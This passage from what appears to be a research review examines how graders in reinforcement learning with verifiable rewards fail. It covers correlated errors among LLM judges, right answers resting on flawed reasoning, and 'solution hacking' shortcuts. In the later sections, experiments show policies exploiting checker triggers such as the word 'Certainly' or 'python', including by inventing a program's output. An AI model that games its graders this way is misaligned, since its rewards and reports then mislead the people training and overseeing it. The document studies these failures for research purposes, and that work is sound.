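$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent language models are of one another. Nine models from seven developers classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

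If $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if they are uncorrelated, and that number falls to one as their correlation rises to 1. Kohli found an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the number above $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6.

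The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% together if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, 9.1% of its verdicts were wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's labels came largely from agreement between judges, so they should be treated with caution, although comparing an answer with a key leaves less room for interpretation.

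Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same one. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Kohli tried other ways to combine the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

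Ambiguity in the sentence pairs can't account for the whole result, though some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has known answers. The panel scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while its best member scored 95.5%.

A panel can still help a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires labelled examples. Kohli's comparison of the panel with its best judge is therefore a demanding one. The tests also covered only choices between fixed options, and judges might make more varied mistakes when they assess long solutions.

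Combining graders works better when they fail for different reasons. Huang and colleagues used a judge only on answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the checker alone accepted 87.7% of correct answers. A small DeepSeek reasoning model alone accepted 72.1%, partly because it overthought easy comparisons. Together they accepted 90.3%.

If their mistakes had been independent, the pair would have missed only about 3% of correct answers instead of nearly 10%, so even a program and a language model tended to miss the same answers. Accepting an answer when either grader accepts it also lets through both graders' false positives, so precision fell from 98.8% for the checker alone to 95.4% for the pair. Pairing the checker with a model trained to verify answers worked better, raising recall to 97.6% with 98% precision.

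### What makes a grader too strict or too lenient

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a grader's errors are false rejections or false acceptances depends more on what it checks and who built it than on what kind of grader it is. Gaps in an answer checker's rules cause it to reject correct answers, while gaps in a test suite allow incorrect solutions to pass.

Gaps in tests can have a large effect on measured success rates. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval 80-fold, models' success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. For MBPP, another programming benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so stricter tests can also reject correct solutions.

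The answer key or reference labels can also be wrong. A checker that matches answers perfectly against a wrong key will reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's solutions and about 20% of the human step labels in PRM800K.

A check's reliability also depends on who writes it. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites for software tasks. These tests were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting a patch known to be correct, and so replaced false positives with false negatives.

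Language models can write reliable checkers for some tasks, though. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each theorem to check proposed counterexamples in group theory, ring theory and number theory. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs, 101 of which the programs had accepted and 76 rejected, and traced no error to a faulty program. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1.7%. These programs were probably easier to get right than the software tests, because they only had to check for specific mathematical properties, whereas a software test must allow for every acceptable way to fix a bug.

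## How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

Most of those tests would count solution B as correct, and how much this matters depends on how common such solutions are. Estimates of the share of right answers with flawed reasoning range from almost none to more than 40%. The studies differ in the tasks and models they cover, but also in what they count as a flaw and who checks for it.

### Competition answers that had to come with a proof

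The best evidence from human graders comes from competition mathematics. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect.

The researchers took 112 of the problems from 2025 contests that mark only the final answer. They kept the solutions with the right answer and had the judges check the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 got similar numbers of answers right, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. If those drops are in percentage points, o3 started just below 90%, and about a third of its right answers came with an invalid proof. Invalid proofs were more common on harder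 problems and in geometry.

The judges made mistakes too. Two of them graded about a tenth of the corpus independently and agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%. That is small next to o3's loss but not next to Gemini's. However, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the true losses are probably larger than the reported ones.

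A proof can also fail because it omits too much, even if everything in it is true. The judges' guidelines allowed minor omissions, but some of o3's loss may still reflect terse writing. The judges graded the proof each model submitted, which can be less complete than the reasoning that produced it.

Expert grading is too slow to follow a model through training, so Ding and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to look for flawed positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. They examined correct solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-1.7B to problems from DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Before any further training, 20% to 40% of these solutions were flawed positives. The researchers also tested possible graders on human-labelled solutions, and many were too strict, flagging things like an unsimplified fraction.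 Stronger models did better, but the 20% to 40% estimate still depends on one model's grading.

### Shortcuts on frontier science questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for "solution hacking" in newer models working on harder material. A model does this when it gets the right answer by guessing, searching or extrapolating from a few cases at the step the question was meant to test. Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to competition and frontier problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three language models voted on whether each solution was a hack.

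The panel flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's, 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 44.1% of the older GPT-4.1's. Gemini's figure may be too low because Gemini was on the panel and couldn't judge its own work, so both remaining judges had to agree before one of its solutions counted as a hack. For most other models, two votes out of three were enough.

Hacking became more common as questions got harder. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a right answer rested on wrong reasoning.

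A hack isn't always a flawed positive in Ding and colleagues' sense. One question gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of six until the product matched. A match proves the answer correct, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the question was meant to test. That is a fair objection in an exam, but the solution may still contain no invalid steps.

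The researchers describe their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had confirmed. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed. If both error rates held everywhere, a true hacking rate of $h$ would produce a measured rate of

$$0.61h + 0.17(1-h).$$

The apparent rate is lower than $h$ only when $h$ is above about 30%. A model that hacked 10% of the time would appear to hack 21% of the time. The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged so few easy solutions, but the figures for the strongest models could be too high or too low.

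A second experiment suggests the panel was detecting real hacking. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of answers that were both right and free of hacking fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy came from hacks, which the models mostly couldn't replace with proper derivations.

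#### Errors that don't affect the argument

Counting false steps gives a different result for similar models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated the errors in all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

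Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two solutions, or 1.3% of the 154. Eight of the other errors were in approaches that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that happened not to change the answer.

One of the two serious cases was a question about a mute on a violin's bridge. Part of it was whether a quantity in a model of the violin went up or down. The quantity was a resonance frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. The policy correctly answered "down", but gave the fall in amplitude as its reason.

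These percentages are imprecise. The physicists and the language models agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 flawed positives. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that the right answers were available during labelling, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss.

### How many answers there are to guess from

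In their study of natural-language feedback, Wang and colleagues found that flawed positives, right answers with invalid reasoning, were extremely rare in mathematics for every model they tested. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions. By contrast, when models chose the better of two responses, 26% to 44% of their right verdicts rested on flawed critiques.

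The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. It is easy to pick the right one of two responses by luck, but hard to hit on the right number. To see how much this could matter, suppose a model reasons soundly with probability $q$ and then always gets the right answer. Otherwise it guesses blindly among $k$ possible answers. The share of its right answers that are lucky guesses is

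$$\frac{(1-q)/k}{q+(1-q)/k} = \frac{1-q}{1-q+kq}.$$

| Possible answers | Lucky share if it reasons soundly 50% of the time | 10% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 96.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% |

How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the answer format. When a problem is so hard that sound solutions are rare, lucky guesses make up a noticeable share of the right answers, even if there are 1,000 possible answers.

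Multiple-choice results fit the pattern. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on Spain's entrance exam for medical specialists. Among right answers, the share in which the model rejected a wrong option for a wrong reason ranged from 13% for Gemma-3-27B to 38% for Qwen3-8B. But a model has several options to reject on each question, so it has several chances to make such a mistake. The language model that graded the explanations also made some errors.

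Blind guessing can't explain the results on contest mathematics. The last row of the table applies to the AIME, which accepts whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding and colleagues' problems also had whole-number answers, and their figure of 20% to 40% is far above anything in that row.

One reason is that models guess better than chance. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, made a small model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. Picking 64 of 1,000 numbers at random would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. If a model can narrow 1,000 answers to 64 that include the right one, the 0.9% in the table becomes 12.3%.

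The right answer was especially easy to reach on problems where the model's written solution had jumped to a correct expression without deriving it, which Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step". The right answer was among the top 64 for 83% of these problems, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed positive. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised answers during its original training, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

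Another reason is that many flaws aren't guesses at all. Annotators sorted the flaws in one model's right-answer solutions into six types, with 131 cases in total. The largest group, with 34 cases, applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 15 contained errors that the question made irrelevant, such as finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asked for $|x|$. A larger answer space would do nothing to prevent these. (To illustrate a third type, numerical coincidence, the researchers use the cancelled sixes in 16/64.)

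### Whether training on results removes the flaws

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that training with an outcome verifier need not preserve flawed positives, even though the verifier gives them the same reward as sound solutions. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

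Call these two success rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so that $\alpha > \beta$, and let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the mean reward is $m = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation $s$, as GRPO does, gives the average advantages

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{s}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{s}.$$

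The average advantage is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones, so training should make sound reasoning more common even though the verifier doesn't check it. Suppose 40% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time while unsound ones succeed 30% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.54, and the average advantages are about +0.72 for sound attempts and −0.48 for unsound ones.

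The result applies to unsound attempts on average, not to flawed positives alone. In this example every right answer gets +0.92, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Unsound reasoning does worse on average only because it also produces many wrong answers, which get −1.08 each. A bad method that always gives the right answer on the training questions avoids this penalty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail this way when earlier training leaves a model with biases that happen to produce right answers.

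#### Counting only sound successes

Their evidence depends on a stricter version of a common measure. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts reaches the right answer. CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if its reasoning is sound as well. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet both conditions, it is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and four reach the right answer but only one of those uses sound reasoning, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

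The difference matters for interpreting earlier work, which found that an untrained model, given enough attempts, solves as many problems as one trained on results. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new ability, but blind guessing would find a given AIME answer 64% of the time with 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with rewards for correct final answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up on pass@K, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another contest set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

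An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged whether the reasoning was sound. The researchers checked by hand cases where it had rejected every attempt at a problem that reached the right answer, and they agreed with the rejections. This check doesn't show how many errors the grader missed. The researchers acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular grader can't find a mistake.

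They have some further evidence against that interpretation. When they trained new copies of the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of training, the copies that learned from later solutions performed better. A copy trained on solutions from the end of training almost matched the trained model on single attempts. But solutions that the grader had marked as unsound also became more useful for training copies as training went on, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of valid reasoning.

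#### The flaws that remain

Training on outcomes didn't remove all the flawed reasoning. On questions the policy had fully learned, almost every answer was right after 400 steps, but the median share of right answers with sound reasoning was only about 70%. A question provides no training signal once every attempt is right, so an outcome verifier can't correct the reasoning in the remaining 30%.

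Ding and colleagues report a similar level but a different trend. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on results, its accuracy rose, but flawed positives stayed at about 30% of right answers. The two findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues followed a fixed set of questions, while an overall rate also depends on which questions the model gets right. In this invented example, the model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one.

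| | Easy: right answers (flawed) | Hard: right answers (flawed) | Overall flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 80 (20) | 10 (7) | 30% |
| Late in training | 100 (15) | 50 (30) | 30% |

The flawed share falls from 25% to 15% on the easy question and from 70% to 60% on the hard one. The overall figure stays the same because more of the right answers now come from the hard question. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on questions the model rarely got right, so a similar shift toward hard questions could explain part of their flat line.

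Training may not improve a model's reasoning on some questions at all. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of questions that models fail to learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When models did answer these questions correctly, the quality of their reasoning, as graded by GPT-5-mini, started low and stayed low.

Flawed positives may still be useful early in training. Ding and colleagues ran a second version of their training in which flawed positives got the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They argue that a weak policy has few fully sound solutions to learn from, so rewarding flawed ones helps it improve faster at first, but that once it can produce sound solutions, the same rewards reinforce flawed reasoning. This is plausible, but the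 comparison used one model and one small exam.

#### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ask whether a model's chain of thought plays any part in how it reaches its answer. Every step could be valid even if the model reached its answer some other way.

Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the chain short after each token and makes the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives its final answer after $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$, the score is

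$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started writing.

For the second measure, sufficiency, another model, GPT-4o-mini, is given the chain with the answer removed and tries to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. The chain passes if both attempts agree.

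Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding it for its results. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. The two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a copy trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The model seems to have learned these tasks without needing the chain of thought, so the reward did little to shape what it wrote there.

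This weakens the assumption behind Wen and colleagues' argument. If the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, sound chains may be no more likely than unsound ones to end in a right answer, and $\alpha - \beta$ shrinks towards zero. But the experiments used small models that hadn't previously been trained to reason at length, and many of the tasks were simple enough to learn without written working. On competition problems, the answer may depend more on the written reasoning.

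Neither measure detects flawed positives directly. If solution A said only "divide top and bottom by 16", it would fail the sufficiency test, because nobody could work out 1/4 from that without seeing the question. Solution B, which writes out 16/64 before cancelling the sixes, would probably pass.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | Material | Models from | Who graded | What counted as a flaw | Share of right answers |
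|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Contest mathematics | 2025 | Human experts | No valid proof | 8% to almost 30% (accuracy lost) |
| Ding and colleagues | Contest mathematics | 2024–2025 | One language model | Any invalid step | 20–40% |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH-500 | 2025 | One language model with reference solutions | Invalid reasoning | Extremely low |
| Ren and colleagues | Competition and frontier science | 2025–2026 | Three language models | Shortcut at the step being tested | 8.2–44.1% |
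| Yeadon and colleagues | Frontier physics | 2026 | Physicists and language models | Any false step | 15.6% |
| The same solutions | Frontier physics | 2026 | The lead author | Error that undermines the argument | 1.3% |

Problem difficulty explains part of the spread. In ProcessBench, right answers with flawed reasoning were far more common on Olympiad-level problems than on school-level ones, even though human annotators applied the same standard to both. Wang and colleagues' result on MATH-500, which is now easy for strong models, is therefore little evidence about the hard questions on which developers most need a reliable reward.

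The form of the answer can matter more than the difficulty of the question. PHYBench is among the hardest sets that Ren and colleagues used, but they found hacking in only 16% of its solutions, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that this is because PHYBench asks for symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

Models also differ in how often their right answers rest on wrong reasoning, even when they get the same number right, as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Newer models generally hack less. When Ren and colleagues compared successive versions, the share of hacked solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, but rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

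The choice of grader could produce differences as large as any of these. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), language models graded solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and o1 to 74.8%. Suppose 20% of a policy's right answers rest on flawed reasoning, and each grader also marks down 5% of the sound solutions. For the same set of solutions, the measured rate of flawed reasoning would be about 21% with Claude Fable 5 as the grader and about 9% with o1.

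Graders also seem to miss faulty reasoning more often when the final answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on mathematics solutions in which people had marked the errors. The model detected 93.5% of the faulty solutions when the final answer was wrong but only 83% when it was right. Rates measured by language models may therefore be too low, although an over-critical grader like those Ding and colleagues tested would raise them.

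Even perfect graders would report different rates if given different instructions. Yeadon and colleagues' two figures, 1.3% and 15.6%, differ twelvefold, although the questions, models and solutions are identical. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to know how often the models reached the right answer by luck, and the higher one to someone who plans to rely on every line of a solution. Neither is quite enough for training, because a slip that doesn't affect the answer to one question may lead to a wrong answer on the next.

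## What models learn from an imperfect result checker

Checkers also misjudge final answers, and the policy learns from those mistakes as if they were correct verdicts. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate, so developers can't decide whether to trust a checker from its error rate alone. The most harmful errors are those where the checker accepts a wrong answer that the policy can learn to produce.

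### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a checker's errors are random, so that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 with probability $1-\rho^-$, and a wrong one earns 1 with probability $\rho^+$. With $r^*=1$ for a right answer and $r^*=0$ for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

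Every solution receives the constant $\rho^+$, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. What remains is the difference between right and wrong answers, which has shrunk from 1 to

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and a coin flip has a $J$ of 0. A checker that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative $J$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this affects a whole training run. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$. If $J$ is positive and the model sometimes succeeds, their equations predict that its accuracy will eventually approach 100%, however small $J$ is, and that random errors will only slow it down. If $J=0$, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, training makes it worse.

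The table applies this to the error rates Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and an LLM judge. The last column assumes that half of the policy's answers are right.

| Grader | $\rho^+$ | $\rho^-$ | $J$ | Advantage gap, $J/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 1.80 |
| LLM judge | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 1.02 |

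Both imperfect graders have a positive $J$, so the theory predicts that both will train the model successfully, the judge at a little over half the checker's speed. But a positive $J$ doesn't mean the judge is safe, because $J$ depends on how many wrong answers the judge accepts, not on what they have in common. If the judge accepts a random third of the wrong answers, a right answer always has a better chance of a reward. But the judge might instead accept every answer with some feature, such as an opening phrase, that a third of the wrong answers share. $J$ would still be about 0.5, but an answer with the phrase would always earn 1, while a right answer without it can earn less on average because the judge rejects some of those. The policy would then get more reward by learning to use the phrase than by learning to solve the problems.

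### How much random error training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that every wrong answer earned a reward and no right one did. $J$ averaged 0.2, yet the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were accurate. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, $J$ was zero and training failed, as the theory predicts.

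Most of the improvement in this experiment didn't require a checker, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Accurate answer checking raised the peak only 5.6 points above that, and the flipped rewards lost 3.8 of those points. These are peak scores on one benchmark, so the proportion is rough, but it suggests that the noise removed much of the benefit of accurate checking.

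Other models and setups tolerate less error. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. They also cite a study of code tests by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye. Flipping up to 15% of verdicts a whole group at a time kept the best reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had instead expected errors scattered among individual answers to do little harm.

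Whether a model can recover fully also depends on how developers train it. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and penalised the policy for drifting from its starting point. According to Gupta and Joshi, such a penalty makes the policy settle at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so longer training alone may not close the gap. DeepSeek and the Tülu team both used such penalties.

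False positives and false negatives can also have different effects at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs, and it scored 20.8 when the checker made no errors. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The formula for the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, may explain the difference. If a model is right 20% of the time and all the errors are false negatives, few answers earn a reward, so $\sigma$ is small and the gap is 1.26. If all the errors are false positives, the gap is only 0.70. The two values are reversed for a model that is right 80% of the time, so false positives should slow learning more only while the model is usually wrong.

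### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

Errors from a wrong answer key aren't random, because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time. When Shao and colleagues replaced the answer key with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model improved nearly as much as it did with the original key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of those "incorrect" answers and found that eight were right. Some original keys had listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had rejected correct answers written in different notation.

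Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data after a fuller check using GPT-5 Pro, a second language model and manual inspection. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 questions, all with wrong answer keys, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting something in a box. Averaged over the tests, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

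The wrong answer keys were easy to match because the model already tended to give those answers. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, and it explored fewer alternatives. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts at each question.

$J$ predicts poorly here too. If the key is wrong, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, so $J$ is negative and accuracy should fall towards zero. Accuracy didn't fall this way, probably because each mistake applied to only one question, while useful habits such as boxing the answer applied to all of them.

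Methods that correct for random errors didn't help. Zhu and Kang tested five improved training methods with half the answer keys wrong, including one that corrects for random errors and was given the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. Human mistakes had a similar effect. The researchers checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones.

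### Errors a model can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker to compare random mistakes with ones a policy could exploit. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The two models started at 20.6% and 16.2% accuracy, and the table shows their accuracy after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, % | OLMo3-7B, % |
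|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

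Both words guaranteed a reward, but the models learned different behaviour from them. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then usually did the arithmetic properly. Progress stalled because nearly every response already earned 1, which left no differences for GRPO to reinforce. With "python", the models learned to write a program they couldn't run and then invent its output. (Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote Python, so the same habit can help one model and ruin another.)

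Egashira and colleagues call the feature that earns the undeserved reward a trigger. To predict the effect of a trigger $t$, they took every response $y$ that contained it and averaged the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect checker would have given:

$$C_t=\operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}.$$

They called this average the conditional advantage. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

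| Phrase | Responses containing it before training, % | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" were almost equally bad signs, but only "reason step by" did visible harm, destroying the model's ability to do the task. The difference appears to be how often the model initially used each phrase. Each group had four responses, so if they were independent, "reason step by" would appear in about 42% of groups and "let me verify" in about 22%. "Let me verify" died out as right answers became more common, while "reason step by" spread until the model was repeating its instructions instead of answering.

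A model can't learn to exploit a trigger it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose almost as if the checker had been perfect. Exploitation also depends on the trigger being rewarded reliably. When "python" received an undeserved reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, because a right answer still received a reward of 1 every time. When it was rewarded 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy didn't fully collapse.

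A checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker that accepted answers close to the true value so that it accepted only those on one side of it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided version pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

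Consistent false negatives were much less damaging when the model could avoid them. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors. If a checker rejects everything in some subject, the model can't avoid the false negatives and learns nothing about that subject. Naturally occurring false negatives do moderate harm. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting them in the *TinyV* experiments raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

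Occasional access to an accurate checker helped with some triggers. When it was used on one step in ten, progress was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Why a rising reward can't settle the question

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide some theory for errors that depend on what the response contains, which the analysis of $J$ leaves out. Let $p$ be the share of responses the checker accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. Assuming that the checker accepts every right answer, accuracy is $p(1-q)$. It falls during training whenever

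$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mark rates of change. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%, accuracy falls from 40% to 36% even though the average reward has gone up.

The process can reinforce itself. As wrong answers make up a larger share of the accepted responses, each update more strongly reinforces the features that distinguish them from right answers. Rewarding right answers also makes accepted errors more likely if those errors resemble right answers more than rejected errors do.

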